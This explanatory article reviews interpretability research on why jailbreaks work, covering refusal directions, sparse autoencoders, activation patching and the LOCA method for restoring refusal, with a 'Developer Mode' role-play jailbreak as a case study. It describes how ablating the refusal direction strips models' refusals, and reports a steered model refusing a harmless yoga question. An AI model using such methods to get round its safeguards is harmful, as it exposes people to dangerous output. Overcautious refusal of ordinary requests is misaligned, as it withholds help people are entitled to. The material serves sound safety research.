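# Jailbreak explanations with unclear concepts: what a working intervention does and does not show

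## How do researchers trace a jailbreak to causes inside a model?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks hide the request inside a role-play, some encode or translate it, and some append a string of text found by automated search. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks from their components, study why these prompts work. They usually record the numbers a model computes on a refused prompt and on a jailbreak, change some of them while the model runs, and check whether the refusal returns. Sometimes a few changes are enough. It is harder to work out what the changed numbers represent, and researchers have to describe that in their own words.

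### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for example, takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The activations at one token position, from the first layer to the last, form the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its result. Attention, one component of a layer, carries information only from earlier token positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token of the reply, and runs again with that token appended.

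A chat model's input contains a few fixed template tokens after the user's text, which mark the end of the request and the start of the reply. Because these post-instruction tokens follow the request, their activations can draw on all of it. They are also the last tokens the model processes before it starts its answer.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. For the activation x = (2, 1) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the strength of x along v is the dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. For example, prompts about violence would produce activations with greater strength along some "violence" direction than prompts about baking would.

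### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can find a direction by comparing two sets of prompts, but they must first choose how the sets should differ. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require that choice. Researchers train this second, smaller network on a language model's activations, and it learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain the motivation: single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. The dictionary therefore has far more features than the activation has numbers.

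The first of the SAE's two equations does the encoding:

$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e)$$

Each row of the matrix W_e belongs to one feature. The encoder multiplies that row by the activation x, adds a bias from b_e, and applies φ, which may for instance turn every negative number into zero. The resulting list f holds one number per feature, and most of them are zero. A feature fires when its number is above zero. The second equation does the reconstruction:

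$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of W_d is the decoder direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, sums the results, and adds a constant vector b_d. So the encoder determines when and how strongly a feature fires, and the decoder direction determines what the feature writes into the activation. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises firing, so a larger α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

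Suppose the encoder returns f = (1.5, 1, 0) for x = (2, 1), the first two decoder directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and b_d is zero. The reconstruction is then 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.7, 0.6). The missing (0.3, 0.4) is the part of the activation that no feature accounts for.

Neither equation includes a concept label, which is a short description of a feature. A person or a language model writes the label afterwards, usually based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

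### Changing an activation

An intervention deliberately changes an activation while the model runs. The three common kinds are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same small example, x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8).

Steering adds a multiple of a direction. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the strength along v from 2 to 5. The researcher has to choose the multiple carefully, because a small one may do nothing and a large one can reduce the output to nonsense. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) settled on a steering strength of 100 for one of Google's Gemma models and 2.5 for a Llama model.

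Activation patching takes the new value from a run on another prompt. If the matching activation on a refused prompt is (1, 3), with strength 3 along v, patching the whole activation replaces (2, 1) with (1, 3). Patching only along v raises the strength from 2 to 3, which gives (2.6, 1.8) and leaves the component perpendicular to v unchanged.

Ablating the direction v means subtracting 2v, which gives (0.8, −0.6) and leaves no strength along v. Ablating an SAE feature subtracts only what the feature contributed to the reconstruction. If the feature with decoder direction v fires at 1.5, the result is (1.1, −0.2), which still has a strength of 0.5 along v. Two papers that both report ablating a concept may therefore have made different changes.

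In this literature, calling a component "causal" means only that the output changes when the researcher changes the component. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish reading activations, which shows what a model represents, from altering them, which shows what it uses. In their example, a model completes a sentence about the city of the Colosseum with "Rome", but switches to "Paris" when the user copies in one activation from a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower. For a jailbreak, researchers copy in an activation from the refused request, hoping the model will refuse instead of complying.

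A patch can also succeed partly, so researchers need a measure of distance. A common one is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far a probability distribution q lies from a reference distribution p and is zero when the two are identical. If the model gives probability 0.9 to a refusing first word and 0.1 to a complying one on the refused request, and the reverse on the jailbreak, the divergence is about 1.76. A patch that changes the jailbreak's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the divergence to about 0.23.

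Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against confusing two results. If patching an activation from the refused run into the jailbreak run brings refusal back, that activation was sufficient to restore refusal. If patching an activation from the jailbreak run into the refused run stops the refusal, the activation it replaced was necessary to maintain refusal. Neither result implies the other. If a model refuses only when two signals are both present, and a jailbreak weakens both, restoring one signal will not bring refusal back, so a search that patches one place at a time will miss both. If either signal is enough, restoring one brings refusal back, but removing one from a refused prompt does not stop the refusal, because the other still produces it.

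*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this blind spot in an idealised mathematical setting. For one simple type of connection, patching one site at a time could not detect 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of cubic functions when there were two sites, and 71.4% when there were five. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patching result concerns the difference between the two prompts and holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher tried.

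### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer and every post-instruction token, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This produced a set of candidate vectors for each model, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on further instructions.

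Adding this vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked to describe the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused and replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction from every layer stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Researchers now call it the "refusal direction", and its strength in the middle layers largely controls whether a model refuses.

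"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" traces a jailbreak to weaker activation along the model's refusal direction. The researchers appended either an optimised suffix or random text of the same length to harmful instructions given to Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. Activation along the refusal direction stayed high with the random text but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimised suffix. The random text rules out the possibility that any suffix of that length would have the same effect. For changes made inside a model, the equivalent is a matched control, an intervention of the same size in the same place that lacks the supposed concept. The paper notes that this analysis covers one model and one suffix.

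Later work found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe cones of directions that can each control refusal. Joad and colleagues computed directions from eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, and refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The main difference was in how the model refused, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. A direction computed from incomplete questions makes a model refuse almost as readily as one computed from dangerous requests, so causing refusal is weak evidence about which concept a direction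 represents.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so a difference between the average activations for the two groups could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the instruction, their activations were closer to those for other instructions of the same harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, they were closer to those for instructions that the model had likewise accepted or refused. Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and report that the cosine between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

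Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A harmful request gave clearer evidence. The unaltered model answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which is a word of refusal but here means that the request is harmless. This result fits a direction that pushes the model towards words of refusal better than one that changes its assessment of the request. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal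 signal while the harm signal stays high.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, divided SAE features in a similar way. They selected features by their effect on refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They treated features that mattered in every category as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features. Turning down the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. This suggests that harm features help drive refusal features. They sorted the features by effect because they did not trust the written explanations, which they say "can be unfaithful".

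The harm and refusal signals are more distinct in some layers than in others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found directions for both signals in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are nearly the same around layer 12 but diverge in the late layers. At layer 27, jailbreaks that assign the model a persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. Jailbreaks that reword the request lowered the harm signal but not the refusal signal, and those that disguise it as code lowered both. The rewording result is hard to reconcile with any account in which the refusal signal alone determines whether the model refuses. However, measurements at layer 27 reveal little about the middle layers, where the refusal signal has most of its influence.

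A direction labeled "harm" may also track something other than harm, because a vector that separates harmful from harmless prompts can pick up any regular difference between the two sets, including how the sentences end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined such a direction in 75 pretraining runs and reports that in 71 of them, the token that ends the instruction explained the direction's readings.

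### From all jailbreaks to a single one

A global explanation gives one account of all jailbreaks. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different kinds, which suggests that they share an internal mechanism. A local explanation identifies which internal changes would have made one particular jailbreak fail. Yeo and colleagues use the same scores for both: they rank features separately for each prompt to get a local set, and average the scores over many prompts before ranking to get a global set. Averaging highlights what jailbreaks have in common, but it can hide a feature that was decisive for one prompt and irrelevant to the rest.

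In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue for local explanations. They reason that different jailbreak strategies may act on different concepts, and that a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks. Their method, LOCA, compares a successful jailbreak with the original request that the model refused, and searches for a small set of patches along SAE features that restores the refusal.

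Such an explanation, global or local, combines the claim that "changing this feature changed the behaviour" with the claim that "this feature means X". The first rests on effect evidence, meaning what the model does when someone changes the feature, and anyone with the model can repeat the experiment. The second usually rests on activation evidence, meaning which inputs make the feature fire, and on someone's interpretation of those inputs. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Arditi's group separated these claims in an early post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They made no claim about what their directions represent, and allowed that it might be "harm", "danger" or "something non-interpretable". Kumar and Ahuja did assign meanings to the features they patched, and concede that they probably misinterpreted one that helped to restore refusal.

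## What if a change restores refusal but its concept makes no sense?

The feature that Kumar and Ahuja probably misread was selected in the last step of an automated search. The search selects changes by how strongly they are predicted to push the model towards refusal, and the researchers look up what the changed features mean only afterwards. The odd feature may be more or less puzzling depending on what the search optimises and when it stops.

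### How LOCA chooses a patch

LOCA works at one layer at a time and copies small parts of the run on the original, refused request into the run on the jailbreak. The jailbreak is usually much longer, so LOCA first uses a rule to pair every jailbreak token with a token of the original. The post-instruction tokens pair one to one because both prompts end with the same template. The other tokens have no natural partners, but the rule must still match each one to a token in the original, even though a jailbreak may wrap a twenty-word question in several hundred words of role-play.

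LOCA measures success by the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the patched jailbreak and those for its reply to the original request. When the model refuses a request, that token is often "I", as in "I cannot help with that". The calculation does not include the rest of the reply.

Each patch changes the activation of one token along one direction v, which comes from the decoder of an SAE:

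$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i - vv^\top h_i + vv^\top h_o$$

Here h_i is the activation at token i of the jailbreak, and h_o is the activation at its partner token in the original request. This is patching along a single direction, as in the earlier example with h_i = (2, 1), h_o = (1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8), where patching raised the strength along v from 2 to 3.

The number of possible patches is enormous. For layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, lists a dictionary of 131,072 features. A jailbreak of 670 tokens therefore offers about 88 million combinations of token and direction, far too many to test one by one. LOCA estimates the effect of each combination instead:

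$$s(i, v) = \left(\nabla_{h_i} L \cdot v\right)\left((h_o - h_i) \cdot v\right)$$

L is the KL divergence. The first factor is the rate at which L changes as the activation moves along v, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation along v. Their product is the predicted change in L. If the gradient at h_i is (0.5, −1), the first factor is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and the second is 3 − 2 = 1, so the patch should lower the KL divergence by 0.5. This is a first-order approximation that assumes the rate stays constant over the whole step, which is only roughly true.

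LOCA applies the patch with the largest predicted drop, recomputes all the scores for the altered run, and selects again, up to 20 patches. If it selects several directions at the same token, it patches the whole subspace they span. SAE directions are rarely perpendicular, so patching them one at a time would disturb the strengths already set along other directions.

The score doesn't depend on a feature's label, or even on whether the feature fires, so LOCA would rank the directions in the same order without the labels.

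### Results against two earlier methods

The jailbreaks came from a dataset of 10,800 attempts by 35 methods. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Field and Casper, 2025) introduced the dataset to train classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak will succeed. The classifiers worked well on the attack families in their training data but poorly on others, which supports explaining jailbreaks one at a time. Kumar and Ahuja kept the pairs in which the model refused the original request and answered the jailbreak, according to the HarmBench grader, a model that classifies whole replies as harmful or not.

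| Model | Eligible pairs | Where LOCA restored refusal | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 225 | early layers, in every case by layer 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-3 | 438 | layer 36 onwards | about 9 |
| Qwen | 222 | layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-2 | 334 | layer 10 | 12 |

A search that never restores refusal counts as 20 patches in the average. For comparison, Kumar and Ahuja point out that earlier steering along the refusal direction changed every input token, which could be 50 to 200 tokens. But that method uses the same direction for every prompt, while LOCA runs a new search for each jailbreak.

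LOCA was also compared with two earlier methods for ranking features, adapted to the same task. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) ranks features by how much they would raise the activation along the refusal direction in a later layer. Yeo and colleagues rank them by their effect on the gap in probability between a refusing and a complying first token. With the same limit of 20 patches, the adapted versions routinely failed to restore refusal. They took about 2 seconds per jailbreak, compared with 7 for LOCA.

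Two differences explain most of LOCA's advantage. Both adapted methods average the gradient over all tokens, so a direction that helps at one token and hurts at another can score near zero. They also rank the candidates only once, so several of the top patches may have nearly the same effect, and those after the first add little. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on Gemma-2 by removing LOCA's features one at a time. Full LOCA did better than versions that ranked only once, whether they scored each token separately or averaged the gradient.

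The comparison is less informative about Yeo and colleagues' original method, which ranks only the ten features per layer whose directions are closest to the refusal direction. They added this filter because ranking all the features often turned up irrelevant ones, which they attributed to the ranking's dependence on the difference between just two output tokens. Kumar and Ahuja's formula for the adapted version has no such filter. Neither does LOCA, which searches the full dictionary for any features that shift the first token. LOCA's objective compares the probabilities of all possible first tokens instead of just two, but it also risks turning up irrelevant features.

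In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly patched instruction tokens, with no preference for words or punctuation. By the middle layers it had shifted towards post-instruction tokens, and the instruction tokens it still selected were often punctuation. This fits the view that a model first computes from the text of a request whether to refuse, and then gathers the result near the end of the prompt.

### One jailbreak, two explanations

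Kumar and Ahuja work through one Llama example in detail, a request for how to acquire firearms illegally. The jailbreak comes from AutoDAN, a method that generates role-play prompts automatically, and tells the model that it is running in a privileged "Developer Mode". They used LOCA to explain this jailbreak once at layer 11 and once at layer 3. The labels in the table are their own readings of the features on Neuronpedia, slightly shortened.

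| Layer | Patched token | Feature | Label | Change in strength | KL after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant", in the template | #31126 | the word "assistant" after harmful chat requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | closing bracket and full stop | #125009 | tokens after a request to generate code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | "fabric", part of "fabricating" | #21337 | generic text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
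| 3 | "assistant", in the template | #66275 | newsletters, website cookies, logging in, email subscriptions | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | closing bracket and full stop | #105801 | full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | a full stop | #105801 | full stops in text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | end-of-turn marker | #30002 | end-of-turn marker after generally harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

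At layer 11, two patches were enough to restore refusal, and both labels make sense. Raising feature #31126 restores a signal that normally follows harmful requests, and lowering #125009 removes one that normally follows requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal concept and led the model to treat working in "Developer Mode" like answering harmless coding questions. The evidence that the model treated the request as harmless is weaker than the evidence that it associated the request with code. A prompt about developers may strengthen a code feature just through its vocabulary, regardless of how the model represents the danger.

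The explanation at layer 3 took five patches and is much harder to interpret. The first patch lowers feature #21337, which has no clear pattern. The patched token is part of an instruction to make up whatever the model does not know, and Kumar and Ahuja rely on this token alone to infer that the model treated inventing such information as harmless. They say the later patches mainly weaken harmless concepts related to continuing a text. Newsletters and chemical companies are harmless topics, but most topics are, so this label would fit a large part of the feature dictionary.

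The fifth patch strengthens #30002, a feature associated with harmless questions, and the model then refuses. If the earlier patches worked by making the prompt look less harmless, this one should have counteracted them. Kumar and Ahuja write, "It is likely we are unable to interpret the final concept correctly." They add that reading LOCA's explanations for Llama's earlier layers was slow and error-prone, and blame this largely on the limitations of SAEs.

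The patched token is part of the template, so it is paired with the same marker at the end of the original request. The patch copies in the original request's strength along the direction, which raised the jailbreak's strength by 0.70. Oddly, then, the plain request for illegal firearms had a higher strength along the "harmless question" direction than the jailbreak did. One ordinary explanation could be that the direction tracks the end of any short, direct question, which describes the original request but not the long role-play.

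That is only a guess about #30002, but other features that fire on such markers also have labels that differ in this way. On Neuronpedia, one language model labelled a layer-11 feature from the same SAE release "Questions and answers", while another said it fires on the tokens that separate turns in a conversation. One label there for a second layer-11 feature is "questions and quotes", and another describes tokens that mark the end of a message. A labeller that looks at the surrounding text can describe a feature quite differently from one that looks at the token itself.

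The two explanations overlap more in the tokens they patch than in the concepts involved. Both include patches at "assistant" and the same closing bracket, but the features at these tokens have unrelated labels at the two layers.

### How much did the last patch do?

The table lists the KL divergence after each patch but not before the first one, so the contribution of the first patch, #21337, is unknown. The next two patches lowered the divergence by 1.32 and 1.72, the fourth by 0.22, and the patch along #30002 by 0.37. Most of the recorded drop came before LOCA patched #30002, the feature that makes no sense.

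Under LOCA's criterion, the model refuses once its most likely first token is the one that opened the original refusal, so a modest change can be enough to cross the threshold. Suppose only two first words are possible and the model gave the refusing one a probability of 0.99 on the original request. The refusing word then becomes the more likely one when the KL divergence drops below about 0.64. The values recorded at layer 3 would correspond to probabilities of roughly 2%, 6%, 35%, 44% and 64% for the refusing word. In this simplified picture, the patch along #30002 raises the probability past 50%, although it adds only 20 percentage points, compared with 29 for the first patch along #105801. At layer 11, the final divergence of 0.04 would correspond to about 93%, which is much further above the threshold.

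The same example shows why the order of the patches matters. Suppose also that each patch adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusal, the logarithm of the ratio of the refusing word's probability to the complying word's. If LOCA had applied the first patch along #105801 last, that patch would have pushed refusal over the threshold, and the refusal would have appeared to depend on full stops in text about chemical companies. The fourth patch might not have been needed, because the refusing word would still have ended up at about 55% without it. Real effects may not add up this way, because a patch can change what later patches do. LOCA selected #30002 in a run that already had four changes, so the effect of patching it in the unpatched jailbreak could be larger, smaller or reversed.

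The five patches together were sufficient to change the first token, but this does not show that each was necessary or that any one would have had much effect alone. "Minimal" here means only that a step-by-step search found a short list, and a shorter one may exist.

The choice of patches is also least reliable at layer 3. Kumar and Ahuja compared the predicted and actual changes in KL divergence for 28,000 patches, taken from 200 jailbreaks at seven layers. The correlation was 0.81, but the errors were largest at layer 3 and much smaller by layer 7. An early patch passes through most of the network before it reaches the output, so assuming a constant rate of change works poorly there. The recorded effect of #30002 isn't in doubt, because LOCA actually applied the patch, but the search may have missed a direction with a larger effect and a clearer meaning.

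Kumar and Ahuja also tested LOCA with two other matching rules, one that pairs the instruction tokens at random and one that pairs tokens with similar activations. Random pairing worked as well as the other rules, a result they call counterintuitive. They suggest that most tokens of the original request share some safety-related signal, so a patch from any of them works. If so, a patch at an instruction token may be weak evidence of how the jailbreak changed that word's meaning. Three of the five patches at layer 3 are at instruction tokens. The other two, along #66275 and #30002, are at template tokens, which keep their exact partners under every rule.

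### A refusal one token long

Kumar and Ahuja judge refusal by the first token so they don't have to generate a full reply after every patch. Arditi and colleagues had used a similar shortcut to filter prompts and compare interventions quickly. They listed the tokens with which each model usually begins a refusal, added up their probabilities, and took the log-odds of the total. For the smallest Gemma model, the only token on the list was "I".

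The shortcut works well on plain questions. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In Llama, "I" opened 99.5% of the refusals and 1.7% of the other replies. In Qwen, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of the refusals and 0.8% of the other replies. However, the team identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which partly guarantees that refusals begin with "I". Llama also answered about nine times as often as it refused, so about 13% of its replies that opened with "I" were not refusals.

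*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a test with independent labels. A language model and human reviewers rated full replies by Llama-3.2-3B to 11,000 prompts. About 88% of the refusals began with "I can't". When a refused prompt was compared with an answered one, Llama gave this opening a higher probability on the refused prompt about 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

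Jailbreaks are harder still, because many dictate how the reply should begin. In 10.0% of Kumar and Ahuja's Llama pairs and 5.5% of their Gemma-2 pairs, the reply to the jailbreak and the original refusal began with the same word. LOCA has almost nothing to minimise in these pairs. One of their examples asks for several pieces of writing and numbers the first with the Roman numeral I, so the reply begins with "I", as the refusal does. In another, the model opens with a refusal and then answers the request in a second, "Developer Mode" reply. A few jailbreak methods account for most of these cases, so Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers can anticipate them.

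The firearms jailbreak uses the same device as the "Developer Mode" example. With a prompt of this type, a reply can begin like a refusal and still go on to answer. Kumar and Ahuja graded full replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than either earlier method at every layer tested. But they graded replies only after all 20 patches, so their results don't show how a full reply would read after the two or five patches in the case study.

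The first token can also change for reasons that have little to do with harm. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama multiple-choice versions of questions it usually refused and told it to answer with a single letter. The probability of a refusing first word fell from about 0.5 to 0.05. When they disabled the ten attention heads that most strongly promoted the answer letters, that probability rose from just under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Part of the refusal came back because the format instruction had less effect. A patch to a jailbreak could work in the same way, by weakening the instruction to play a role. "I" might then become the most likely first token without any change in how the model represents the danger of the request.

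### An earlier feature without a name

A year before LOCA, Lee, Breck and Arditi found a feature of unclear meaning during a two-week project on Gemma-2-2B. They wanted to know what makes the model produce the refusal direction. They measured the activation along that direction at layer 15, on the last token of the prompt, and computed its gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5. The dot product of this gradient with a feature's decoder direction predicts how strongly the feature would promote refusal. They summed these predictions over all tokens and examined the features with the highest totals.

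They wrote three harmless prompts near the border of refusal: one about hugging a person, one about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and one about getting paid by a client. The model answered all three. For the laboratory prompt, the top five features included features they labelled "Death", "Infectious Disease" and "Apocalypse". When they steered along the infectious disease feature, the model refused and warned of a potentially dangerous pathogen. The reason it gave matched the label, which is better evidence for the label than refusal alone. LOCA's first-token criterion cannot provide this evidence, because a refusal can start with "I" whatever the reason for it.

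Feature 2213 ranked fourth for the laboratory prompt. Its automatic label on Neuronpedia refers to phrases about complex causes and effects, particularly in science or medicine. Lee, Breck and Arditi left their own summary blank and listed the feature among those they could not interpret, asking why it had such a high gradient. For this prompt, they show steering results for the death, infectious disease and apocalypse features but not for 2213. Its influence on refusal is therefore only predicted from the gradient, whereas Kumar and Ahuja applied the patch along #30002.

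A reader of the post later went through the texts that activate feature 2213 and found that it mostly fires on innocuous-looking tokens at the ends of phrases. These phrases tend to describe a legal, medical or social process that leads to something terrible, such as cancer or poisoning. The reader suggested the label "a complex or technically-involved process leading to a dramatically bad outcome" and added that such a feature would naturally promote refusal. Arditi replied that this seemed right.

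The proposal is plausible, because the automatic label captured the causes and effects but left out that the effects were bad. But the reader already knew that the feature was supposed to promote refusal, and nobody in the exchange tested the new label on fresh text. The case is also easier than #30002. Adding "bad outcome" to the label of 2213 makes its influence on refusal unsurprising, while the label of #30002 suggests the opposite influence. For the hugging prompt, Lee, Breck and Arditi found that the features with the most negative influence on refusal had friendly labels such as "Social gesture", "Farewell" and "Hello". A feature for harmless questions would seem to belong with those.

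These results all come from three prompts, which one of the researchers called "very cherry-picked" in the comments. He did not expect the method to find very interpretable features for prompts far from the border between refusing and complying. Yeo and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the features they selected were neither immediately interpretable nor obviously relevant.

Both teams checked whether arbitrary features would have worked as well. For the hugging prompt, Lee, Breck and Arditi found that steering along randomly chosen features raised the activation along the refusal direction less than steering along the top-ranked ones. Yeo and colleagues turned down their harm features on harmful requests, which lowered the probability of "I" as the first token by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Turning down a random set a hundred times larger lowered it by only 0.06 and 0.04. These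 controls make it unlikely that the chosen features worked just by disturbing the model, but they do not test whether the features' labels are correct. Kumar and Ahuja compared other ranking methods and matching rules to assess how well their search performs. Those comparisons do not include a change of 0.70 along a random direction at the same end-of-turn marker, after the same four patches.

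## How are features and their labels made, and how do they fail?

Kumar and Ahuja get the meanings of their features from Neuronpedia, which shows texts that activate each feature. A label like "harmless questions" for feature #30002 can be wrong because it describes the feature badly, or because the feature is so patchy, or so much an artifact of training, that no description would fit.

### From example texts to a score

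Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, say that an SAE's dictionary usually has 16,384 to 262,144 features, and that studies that inspect features by hand typically cover around a hundred. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model, rather than people, write descriptions of single neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presents an open-source pipeline that does this for SAE features, and some version of the procedure is now standard.

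Researchers run the language model and the SAE over a large body of text, record where each feature fires and how strongly, and keep a small set of passages per feature, often those where it fires most strongly. They show these passages to a language model, called the explainer, and ask what the passages have in common. In one of the prompts that the research group EleutherAI tried, the explainer lists up to five interesting tokens, looks for properties the passages share, lists the next tokens that the feature makes more likely, and then writes the label.

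Another language model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict what the feature does on new passages. A detection score measures how well the scorer separates passages on which the feature fires from those on which it doesn't. A fuzz score measures how well it identifies whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that made the feature fire. An embedding score replaces the scorer with a model that turns the label and the passages into vectors, and measures whether the label lies closer to the firing passages than to the others. All these scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

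In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored labels for SAEs with about 32,000 features, using 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages per feature. The average detection score was 0.72, with a quarter of the labels above 0.8 and a quarter below 0.62. With a typical label, the scorer did much better than guessing but still misjudged more than a quarter of the passages.

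### High precision, low sensitivity

A feature can have high precision and still miss most of the texts its label describes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are harmful requests, and a feature labeled "harmful requests" fires on 20 texts, 19 of which are harmful requests. Its precision is 95%, because 19 of the 20 texts it fires on match the label. Its sensitivity is only 19%, because it fires on 19 of the 100 harmful requests. Someone who reads only the texts it fires on will think the label is almost perfect, because they won't see the other 81 harmful requests.

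A detection test mostly misses the problem. The scorer gets 95% of the firing texts right. Only 81 of the 9,980 non-firing texts are harmful requests, so a random sample of them contains hardly any, and the scorer gets about 99% of that sample right, so the label scores 0.97 overall. If the non-firing sample consisted entirely of harmful requests, the scorer would get all of them wrong and the label would score 0.48.

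Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, make the test harder by choosing sentences that don't make the feature fire but closely resemble ones that do. This makes it easier to refute a label that is too broad. They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that labellers often overlook features that respond to several unrelated things.

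In the example, the fault may lie with the label or with the feature. If the 19 harmful requests all concern weapons, the feature is regular and "requests about weapons" would be a better label. If they have nothing else in common, rewording the label won't help. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates the two possibilities by testing features without their labels. For each feature, the team collected 15 passages that made it fire and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. In early trials, the feature was less likely to fire on the new texts when the instructions included an automatically generated label. The team thinks this is because such labels are sometimes too general.

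They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, and 2,061 passed their filters. Most of these had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters then checked whether flaws in the new texts explained the failures. Without knowing where each text came from, the raters found 79% of the texts that had failed to fire the feature indistinguishable from its known examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

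About 6% of the features that looked interpretable failed to fire on at least half of the texts they should have fired on. This figure leaves out many of the harder cases, because the test only included features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and kept firing when the passages were cut to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 79% of the sample, and a feature that tracks a long role-play could easily be among those removed. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

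Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features in TopK SAEs still fire when the text is paraphrased. In these SAEs, only the k highest-scoring features can fire on each activation, so a feature just above the cutoff can stop firing if a small change in wording makes another feature score higher. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, common features almost always survived paraphrasing. For features that fired on only 0.5% to 5% of activations, the average survival rate was about 0.65 with k = 32 but 0.50 with k = 128. Dictionary size made a difference of less than two percentage points. Reconstruction, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, improved as k grew, so an SAE can score better while its rarer features become less reliable. Tian and colleagues found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features, but they averaged over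 all the features that passed their filters and mostly used SAEs without a fixed k.

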